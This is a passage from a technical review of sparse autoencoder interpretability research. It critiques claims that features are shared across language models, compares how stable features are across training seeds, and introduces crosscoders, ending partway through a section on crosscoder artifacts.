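One of McCann's baselines suggests that a high explained variance is easy to achieve. On the toy models, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations of another model. Gaussian noise has no sparse features, so matching the mean and covariance is enough to recover most of the variance. The rotated activations do leave less variance unexplained (1% to 2.4%) than the noise does (2% to 6%), and shared features might account for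 that. But this difference is much smaller than the jump from a negative score to 0.98.

McCann uses the baseline to show how bad the uncorrected transfer is. The accompanying forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, describes the baseline as noise reconstructing the activations better than sibling models do. Taken literally, this can't be right, because noise independent of the activations would give twice the error of guessing the mean, a score of −1. The baseline score makes sense if the SAE was reconstructing the noise, but in that case it is more of a problem for the rotated result than for the uncorrected one.

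An SAE can reconstruct noise because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. With 128 dictionary entries, one for each direction along each of 64 axes, it could copy any 64-dimensional activation vector exactly. McCann's toy dictionaries have at least 512 entries. Only the sparsity penalty discourages copying, so the number of features that fire on a typical token is important, but McCann doesn't report it.

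Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and on a copy with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer. The explained variance averaged 0.75 for the trained model and 0.71 for the randomised one. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even if the model has learned almost nothing.

McCann reports no Gaussian baseline for Pythia, so it isn't clear how impressive 0.85 to 0.99 is there. A harder baseline would ignore which token is which and rotate B so that its direction of largest variance lines up with A's, its second largest with A's second largest, and so on. If this recovered nearly as much variance as the Procrustes rotation, the Procrustes result would show little more than that the two models have similar covariances.

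### Individual features match less well

McCann also compared the models token by token. The test runs the same text through two models, applies the first model's SAE to both, and correlates each feature's activations on one model with its activations on the other. A high correlation requires the feature to fire on the same tokens in both models, which matching covariances alone don't guarantee.

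On Pythia, the rotation raised the mean correlation at each point in the stream from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to 15–51%. In the toy models with shared input and output weights, the rotation raised the correlations from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74.

This is the best evidence in the preprint that the models share something beyond their covariances. But even with a correlation of 0.44, a feature's activation on one model predicts only about 19% of the variance of its activation on the other.

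High explained variance is compatible with low correlations because a few strong features can dominate the variance. Suppose ten features account for 95% of the variance and 4,000 rare ones account for the rest. A rotation that matched the ten perfectly and none of the others could still reach an explained variance of 0.95, while the mean correlation across all features would be close to zero.

McCann suggests that the models also differ by something other than a rotation, especially near the output. This may be true, but poor SAEs would also lower the correlations, so better ones could reveal more agreement. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, only 2 to 4% of feature pairs passed their filters, compared with 20 to 30% for public SAEs, some of which had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. Lan and colleagues considered their own SAEs undertrained, and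 McCann's were trained on about 1,500 times fewer distinct tokens than those.

The correlations are also lower than the mean of 0.76 between two Pythia-160M models reported by Wang and colleagues, who chose the best match among all the features of a second set of SAEs. McCann uses a stricter test, following one feature from model to model.

The test doesn't compare the SAE's features with directions that aren't features. After a good alignment, the activations along *any* direction should correlate somewhat between the models. If random directions, passed through a ReLU with a similar threshold, correlated as well as the features did, the result would reflect the similarity of the two spaces as a whole rather than anything specific to the features. Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures of neurons for much the same purpose.

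### The decoder cosines are too high

The most puzzling results in the preprint come from a comparison without rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the SAEs' decoder directions without aligning the models' coordinates. In the intermediate layers of Pythia, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5. The best cosines averaged between 0.91 and 0.93 in those layers and 0.89 in the toy models.

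McCann's explanation is that the decoder directions agree between models while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a rotation of the residual stream turns encoder and decoder directions by the same amount, so the decoder directions should disagree too.

The reported rotation lets us check how serious the conflict is. For any rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

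and $\mathrm{tr}(R)/d$ is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. With $d = 512$ and a distance of 31.99, this average is 0.0006, so the rotation turns a typical direction by about 90°. If two models shared every feature and both SAEs found them all, the best raw cosines should still be near the chance level of 0.16. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of only 23°. Even in the toy models with shared input and output weights, the distances imply an average cosine between 0.1 and 0.3, far below 0.89.

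Neither the preprint nor the post resolves this. The most likely explanation, though only an inference, is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and training moved their decoder directions very little. If two copies of a direction each turn by $\theta$ in unrelated ways, the cosine between them becomes $\cos^2\theta$, which is 0.92 when $\theta$ is about 16°. Such a small turn is plausible for SAEs trained on so little text, but McCann doesn't describe their starting weights.

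The high cosines look even stranger given that Paulo and Belrose found 30% of features in common between SAEs trained on the *same* model. But the methods aren't identical. EleutherAI, the research group that released the Pythia models, mentions earlier work in which ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty like McCann's were quite stable across seeds.

Alternatively, the decoder directions in every SAE may cluster around one or two directions that the models happen to share. Then even features that don't match would have high cosines. McCann could check this by reporting the typical cosine between randomly chosen features.

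The obvious test is to rotate B's decoder directions and measure the cosines again. If the models share features in different coordinates, the rotation should raise the cosines. If the agreement comes from common starting weights, a random rotation should lower them to about 0.16. McCann reports explained variance and firing correlations after the rotation, but not decoder cosines. Giving each SAE its own seed would be another easy test.

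McCann reports that only 62% of features in the last layer have a match above 0.5, and attributes this to the output matrix, which reads from each model's own coordinates. But if the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the same is true in every layer, so this doesn't explain why the other layers agree so well.

McCann also presents the high cosines as a reproduction of earlier work, and wrongly states that Bricken and colleagues reported decoder cosines in the high 0.9s as evidence of universality. Bricken and colleagues compared models A and B using the correlations between activations and between logit weights, neither of which depends on the residual stream's coordinates. McCann cites Lan and colleagues as well, but they too pair features by activation correlation, and they chose measures that rotations don't affect because each model learns its own coordinates. Comparing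 raw decoder directions makes sense for two SAEs trained on the same model.

### Is the rotation random?

McCann claims that the rotation is large and, more strongly, that it is statistically indistinguishable from a draw from the Haar distribution, the uniform distribution over all rotations. McCann asks readers to scrutinise this second claim in particular.

The main evidence comes from the rotation's eigenvalues. Any rotation splits the space into planes and turns each by some angle, though it may also leave some directions fixed or reverse them. The eigenvalues represent these angles as points on a circle. For a random rotation in many dimensions, the angles are spread almost evenly. McCann pooled 28,672 eigenvalues from 56 fitted rotations and compared them with 5,120 from simulated random ones, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.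 The gap was 0.0027 and the p-value was 1.000.

An eigenvalue test can rule out randomness but can't establish it. For example, the rotation that moves every coordinate along by one place, with the last becoming the first, isn't random, but it would pass both of McCann's main checks. In 512 dimensions, its eigenvalues are spaced perfectly evenly around the circle, and its distance from the identity is exactly 32 because no coordinate stays in place.

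McCann also measures how far each fitted rotation is from the nearest reordering of the coordinates, a check that would catch this example. The distance is about 29.6, as it would be for a random rotation. But we can write the same shift in another set of axes, as $QPQ^\top$, where $P$ is the shift and $Q$ is a fixed rotation. This leaves the eigenvalues and the distance from the identity unchanged, and for most choices of $Q$ the resulting matrix is far from every reordering. One fixed matrix, used for every pair of models, could therefore pass all these checks.

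The p-value of 1.000 is also less impressive than it looks, because the test assumes independent draws and the eigenvalues of a random rotation aren't independent. They repel each other, so they spread out more evenly than independent draws would, which makes the gap smaller. Two independent samples of this size would typically have a gap of about 0.013, five times the one McCann found. The p-value therefore has no clear meaning here. McCann tried to address the dependence by running the test on each rotation separately, but this doesn't help, because the repulsion is between eigenvalues of the same matrix.

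The distance from the identity could also miss a single direction that the rotation leaves in place. If the rotation scrambled the other 511, the distance would be 31.97, well within the range that McCann observed. This would matter if the direction were an outlier that both models shared.

Still, the claim is plausible because the residual stream is symmetric under rotation. The main exception is that training with Adam makes certain axes special, so a more informative test would check whether the fitted rotations map one model's outlier coordinates to the other's.

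Random-looking rotations are not evidence for universality, because Procrustes alignment always returns a rotation and would return a random one for two models with nothing in common. To tell whether the models share anything, we would need to know how close B's rotated activations are to A's on the same tokens. McCann doesn't report this, though it would have been easy to compute from the same fit.

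### Do the models compute the same function?

McCann's version of the hypothesis is that whole transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. This is approximately true of the toy models' outputs, which agree closely. It is too strong for Pythia, since van der Wal and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds agree only moderately on multiple-choice questions.

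Even the toy models differ internally by more than a rotation. McCann searched for the changes of coordinates that bring one model's weights closest to another's, also allowing attention heads and neurons to swap places. The largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was still between 0.26 and 0.30, far above the target of 0.001 set in advance. McCann then used one model to predict how much removing each of ten components would reduce the performance of an aligned copy. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even when their corresponding components contribute differently.

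The preprint also tests steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. McCann computed three for one Pythia model, each as the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of sentences, such as positive and negative ones. When added to other models without a rotation, each vector changed their predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed the original model's.

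McCann calls this inverted transfer, and the post says that the vectors steer the other models in the opposite direction. The measurements don't show that for Pythia, because they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change in the predictions but not its direction. A random rotation would also leave the vector roughly at right angles to the correct one, not opposite to it, and a vector in an irrelevant direction could still disrupt the other model a great deal. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first, which is sensible if the alignment is good, but neither text reports any results from trying this.

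Coordinates also change within a single training run. McCann compared a Pythia model's checkpoint at step 3,000 with its final checkpoint at step 143,000. Applying an SAE trained on one checkpoint to the other gave an explained variance of −0.86 in layer 3, and a rotation raised this to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which implies an average cosine of 0.72, so a typical direction turned by about 44°. The recovery was worse than between fully trained models with different seeds, which suggests that training changed more than the coordinates. However, this is a single comparison, and McCann considers it the most dubious part of the work.

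McCann proposes that the hypothesis would be refuted if the rotation failed to improve the explained variance for some pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. This test is too easy to pass, because a rotation that merely gave the two models similar covariances would probably be enough.

### The same arrangement with different features

Lan and colleagues test the weaker claim that feature spaces have a similar shape even if the individual features differ, which they call analogous feature universality. They mention earlier findings that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If one dictionary had twelve features around such a circle and another had four, one for each season, few features would match exactly, but both would describe the same circle.

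Unlike McCann, they compared models of different sizes or generations, using the SVCCA and RSA scores for paired features described in the previous section. They paired the features of Pythia models using about 30,000 tokens of web text, and those of Google's Gemma models using 22,500.

| Models and layers | Share of pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA | RSA, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
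| Gemma 2 2B (layer 11) and 9B (layer 21) | Usually about 20% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version (layer 12) | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B (layer 25) | 7% | 0.3 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Almost every pair of layers from Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and from Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, scored significantly higher than random pairings, but layer 0 never did. Scores were highest between the middle layers of the two models. In Pythia, for example, layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer one. Early layers had much lower scores, and late layers were in between.

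The RSA scores are low, but the arrangements don't necessarily differ. Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. In thousands of dimensions, most features are almost at right angles, so nearly all distances are close to 1.41 and their ranking is mostly noise. The instruction-tuned model gives a rough idea of how high the score can get. It started as a copy of the model it is compared with, and even this pair reached only 0.25. The score of 0.195 for two models of different sizes is close to that, though the filters kept different shares of the features.

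A high SVCCA score such as 0.70 doesn't show that the angles between features are the same in both models, because SVCCA allows the retained directions to be stretched as well as rotated. It supports the weaker claim that a linear map, which need not be a rotation, relates the two arrangements.

In the harder test, which shuffles the pairs within one topic, Lan and colleagues compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. These are the SVCCA scores:

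| Topic | Pythia features | Pythia score | Pythia shuffled | Gemma features | Gemma score | Gemma shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
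| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Every group except countries in Gemma scored significantly above the shuffled pairs, which is good evidence that the pairing matters even among related features. The shuffled scores rise as the groups get smaller, so the gap between emotions (0.83) and time (0.59) slightly overstates how much better the emotion features match.

Lan and colleagues also found that features can fire together without having the same arrangement. Some sets of feature pairs had a fairly high mean activation correlation, such as 0.6, but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. A researcher using just one of these measures would have called the features shared based on correlation or unrelated based on arrangement.

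The results cover a minority of each dictionary, since the filters usually removed about 80% of the pairs. Lan and colleagues accept this, saying they expect similar subspaces rather than a match between entire feature spaces. The small samples of text exclude more features. The base64 feature in Gemma 3 27B is active on about one token in 100,000, so a feature that rare would probably not fire at all in 22,500 tokens. Changing the dataset and the number of tokens didn't alter the results drastically, so the arrangement of common features seems fairly robust, but rare features are mostly untested.

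## Does the same model yield the same features twice?

When researchers train two SAEs on the same model, with the same data and settings but different starting weights, the SAEs usually share some features and differ in the rest.

Differences between SAEs can look like differences between models. Suppose models A and B have exactly the same features, and each SAE finds a random 60% of them. A feature in A's dictionary then has a 60% chance of appearing in B's, and the same chance of appearing in a second dictionary for A. Someone with only one dictionary per model might wrongly conclude that B lacks 40% of A's features. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model controls for this effect, which accounted for much of the measured disagreement in the Pythia-160M study by Wang and colleagues.

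The control is also easier to run. Both SAEs are trained on the same activations, so their directions share coordinates and can be compared by cosine similarity without any rotation. But the SAEs need different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another group found that features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 matched well.

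### One-to-one matching

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the first step is to decide which feature to compare with which. Take two SAEs with three features each and these cosines between their directions:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

X is the best match for both P and Q, which leaves Y without a partner. If we pair P with X first, because 0.90 is the highest cosine in the table, Q is left with Y and R with Z, for a total of 1.60. Pairing P with Y and Q with X gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05, the highest total of the six possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every possibility, but it is still slow for large dictionaries because the work grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI needed eight hours and over 300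 GB of memory to match two SAEs with 131,000 features each.

Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They call a feature shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the encoder cosines in the example were similar to those in the table, P and Q would be shared and R would not.

The threshold is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. The exact cut-off matters little because most real pairs have either high or low cosines. The matching method matters little too, since the proportion of shared features hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose instead let each feature take its best match.

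### How many features come back?

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for their larger dictionaries on Llama 3 8B. EleutherAI's earlier blog post on the same work gives about 53% for what looks like the same setup, with the same layer, dictionary size and amount of training data. Neither text explains the difference, so a ten-point gap between two studies of this kind may not mean much.

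With nine SAEs instead of two, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other SAE, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight others. Features must therefore vary widely in how likely they are to recur, from those that appear in nearly every SAE to those that rarely appear in a second.

The SAE's design also affects the overlap. Most of these SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activation. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$, and more overlap with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more with each other than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity.

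Lan and colleagues ran the control for their method with two TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m. Comparisons within the same layer averaged 0.376, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores 1. They don't specify whether this is an SVCCA score, but if it is, it is lower than any of their scores for individual topics between two different Pythia models. This is probably because the test used their own undertrained SAEs instead of public ones. Poor SAEs can apparently lower the score more than a difference between models does.

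Agreement was much higher on a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Two ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, and their features matched one to one. The model, the data and the SAE type all differ from the Pythia experiment, so we can't tell which of them caused the improvement.

### Are the unshared features real?

To test whether features found only once are interpretable, Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature from examples, then measured how well the explanation predicted whether the feature fires on new text. This detection score averaged 0.72. It tended to be higher for features that appeared in more SAEs, but many features from a single SAE also had good explanations. One such feature, with a score of 0.865, fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned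 partner in the second SAE fires on short pieces of text inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.1.

Rarity explains only some of the missing features. All nine SAEs generally find the features that fire most often, while the rarest features generally appear in only one. But many unshared features fire more often than some features that all nine share.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that we should not treat its dictionary as the complete list of features the model uses. Good explanations alone aren't enough to show that the unshared features are real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of those features also had high detection scores. A pattern in the text can give a feature a sensible explanation even if the model has learned nothing.

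### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. All 96 saw the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For a feature $i$ with decoder direction $d_i$, they estimated the probability that it reappears in a new SAE:

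$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $d_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, so an unstable feature appears in at most four of the other 95 SAEs.

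About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average probability was 0.75, so we should expect to find 75% of one SAE's features in any other. This is much higher than the 42% on Pythia-160M, partly because the rule ignores encoder directions, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes also differ.

Unstable features mostly have explanations about a word's spelling, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", while stable features more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". The word "phrase" appears in 32% of the explanations of stable features and 4% of those of unstable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

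To measure how much stable and unstable features contribute, the researchers set randomly chosen features to zero and recomputed the reconstruction. They then put the new reconstruction back into GPT-2 and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the predictions far more.

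This is reassuring for anyone comparing models, because the features most likely to be missing from a dictionary by accident also matter least to the average prediction. But an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of features that matter only in unusual situations. For example, a feature that detects a rare kind of dangerous request could be unstable and have almost no effect on the average loss.

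### The same subspace with different directions

When an unstable feature does not reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activation space, or it may have covered it with other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues think the second case is common.

In a plane, for example, three directions at 120° to one another can express any vector using at most two positive strengths, because every vector lies between two neighbouring directions. If we turn all three directions by 60°, they can still do this, but the highest cosine between an old direction and a new one is 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the two dictionaries share no features, although they cover the same plane.

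To test whether this could produce the instability they saw, the researchers built data from 100 known feature directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight of the 100. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly every time. The features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. Yet the subspaces the SAEs learned for them were clearly more similar between seeds than random subspaces would be.

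In GPT-2, unstable directions occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones. In equally large samples, the unstable directions filled 59–65% of the 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 80%, as measured by effective rank. The subspace that best fits one SAE's unstable features also fits another's almost equally well. This fit is weak evidence on its own, because a random subspace of about 450 dimensions (59% of 768) would capture 59% of the variance of randomly chosen directions.

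In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their decoder directions, then applied it to another SAE. It worked almost as well there, scoring about 0.7 on F1, which penalises both missed features and false alarms. Labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2, since only about a tenth of them are. Unstable features therefore come from a recognisable part of the activation space that is largely the same for every seed.

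Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. When one does, there may be no fact about which directions in the subspace are the model's own features, or there may be a fact that a standard SAE cannot detect. Their synthetic data is an example of the second case, because they built the 20 directions in the plane into the data as true features.

### The case that SAEs can agree

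Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of this inconsistency is avoidable and that researchers should report a consistency score for every SAE alongside its reconstruction error. If features change from run to run, nobody can reuse the work of interpreting them, and explanations of a model's behaviour based on those features will be hard to replicate.

Their proposed score is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching of the $n$ decoder directions:

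$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings $\pi$, so the score for the table above would be 2.05/3, or 0.68. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored 0.80.

This figure is an average cosine, so it doesn't contradict the 42%, which is the share of features that pass a strict test. If 70% of features had a cosine of 0.95 with their partner and the rest had 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% had no good match. In one of the comparisons by Song and colleagues, 17% of pairs had a cosine below 0.58. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, which is a fair way to show how consistent SAEs can be but doesn't show how consistent a typical SAE is.

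Their data does support using cosines to compare features. A language model rated the similarity of the explanations of paired features from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Frequency mattered here too, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. A dictionary satisfies the *spark condition* if no two combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activation vector. Given enough suitable data, any two such dictionaries that reconstruct it perfectly with $k$ features at a time must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features.

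The theorem is correct but has little bearing on SAEs trained on language models. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and the theorem requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 features and $k = 64$. The spark condition can also fail, and it must fail in the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Their experiment is therefore compatible with the theorem. Features are recoverable when they are spread out enough for sparse combinations to be unique, and features crowded into a subspace violate that assumption.

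### Which changes raise agreement?

Changing the type of SAE has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
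| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The SAEs in the first two rows reconstruct about equally well. The ReLU SAE has far fewer unstable features, but it uses almost three times as many active features per token.

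Song and colleagues found the opposite order, with TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones. They report that their ReLU SAEs had many features that almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency. A feature that never fires, called a dead feature, gets almost no training signal, so it stays close to its random starting direction and has no match in another SAE. The two groups may have found different orders because they handled dead features differently, but neither group tested this.

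Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to remove dead features and instability together. If a single feature with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ has to rebuild an activation vector that points along $d$, and there are no offsets, it can do so exactly only if $e \cdot d = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, many features are near this value and many others are near zero. Aligned training forces the product to be 1 for every feature by adding the right multiple of $d$ to a freely learned vector $a$:

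$$e=a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

For instance, if $d = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0.4, 0.5)$, then $e = (1, 0.5)$, so the encoder direction can still tilt away from the decoder direction.

With this change, Brzozowski and Chung report almost no dead features, better reconstruction, and higher cosines between SAEs with different seeds. But fewer dead features would raise the average cosine even if the other features were no more consistent. If 20% of features were dead with a best cosine of 0.15 and the rest had 0.9, the average would be 0.75, and leaving out the dead features would raise it to 0.9. The average for features that fire in both versions would measure the benefit better. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) similarly counts a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1.

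More training data also helps SAEs learn the same features, even after reconstruction has almost stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 and 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner for encoder and decoder | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, shared |
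|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens already reconstructed almost as well as the reference, even though most of their features failed the strict test.

These comparisons vary the amount of data, not the seed, and the SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 features, this would happen by chance in fewer than one in 16,000 pairs. If the starting weights were the same, agreement between different seeds would probably be lower than in the table. The very low figure for 5 million tokens also adds to the doubts about the high decoder cosines in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, whose SAEs were trained on far less text.

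More training data doesn't seem to eliminate the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. A larger dictionary had no consistent effect. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

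They had more success combining several SAEs. They pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed about as well. However, the method requires several training runs, and the measure it improves is the same one used to select the features. Some features also became less stable during the final training, which suggests that less reproducible directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

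### Does agreement mean the features are right?

Two SAEs can both recover the true features and still learn different dictionaries. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 dictionary entries on it. The average cosine similarity between the true features and their best one-to-one matches in an SAE's dictionary was 0.95, so each SAE had found nearly all of them. The average between two SAEs was only 0.77, because their spare entries differed.

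SAEs can also learn the same features consistently when those features are wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data (apart from their signs), so its consistency score would be a perfect 1. But those directions are at right angles, and there are no more of them than dimensions, so it cannot recover features in superposition. Shared starting weights can also produce misleading consistency, and Brzozowski and Chung say this is why archetypal SAEs, another proposed remedy, had looked so stable.

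Song and colleagues treat consistency as a practical lower bound on correctness, because in their synthetic tests the agreement between SAEs tracked the recovery of the true features and did not exceed it. This is reasonable evidence for the SAEs they tested, but the example of principal components shows that the bound can't hold for every method. The experiment with 160 entries shows that a low consistency score doesn't prove failure.

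A more informative control uses a GPT-2 with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on it, most of the stable features disappeared. A feature's stability in the trained model is therefore evidence that the feature reflects something the model has learned, and is probably not just a product of the architecture, the text or the SAE's training method. The feature could still be a consistent mixture of several properties.

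Stable features also make better starting points for comparing models. Researchers could train several SAEs on each model, choose the features that reappear in nearly all of A's SAEs, and use activation correlation to look for each one in all of B's SAEs. If B has a feature that each SAE has a 95% chance of finding, the chance that three independent SAEs all miss it is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000.

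## Can one feature dictionary serve several models?

The most direct test of a shared feature basis is to train one dictionary on several models, instead of training one for each and matching the features afterwards. This prevents the models from appearing to differ just because their SAEs started from different seeds. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the same idea to follow features across the checkpoints of a training run.

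The experiments below use models that differ in size, family or fine-tuning, and none tests models that differ only in their training seed. Such models should be more alike, so a dictionary that works across the models below would probably work across seeds too, but this evidence is indirect.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads and rebuilds several sets of activations at once. They describe the note as preliminary. For two models A and B, the method has four steps:

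1. Run the same text through both models and collect their activation vectors $x^A$ and $x^B$ for each token.
2. Feed both vectors to an encoder, which computes a single strength $f_j$ for each dictionary entry $j$.
3. Rebuild each model's vector from these common strengths, using that model's own decoder directions: $\hat x^A = b^A + \sum_j f_j d_j^A$ and $\hat x^B = b^B + \sum_j f_j d_j^B$.
4. Train the encoder and both decoders to minimise

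$$\|x^A-\hat x^A\|^2+\|x^B-\hat x^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\big)$$

In the earlier example, base64 has the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. On a token with base64 at strength 2, a crosscoder can rebuild both vectors exactly using one entry with $f = 2$, $d^A = (1, 0)$ and $d^B = (0, 1)$, so there is no need to find a rotation between the models first. But fitting a crosscoder doesn't show whether such a rotation exists, because each direction in B can be set independently of the others.

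Researchers identify differences between the models by comparing the lengths of the decoder directions. If the length of $d_j^B$ is close to zero, they count feature $j$ as specific to A.

### Features that falsely look model-specific

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that these lengths can be very misleading. They trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and scored each feature by

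$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A feature counts as chat-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9 and as shared if $\Delta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sparsity penalty in step 4 can push $\Delta$ towards 1 in two ways.

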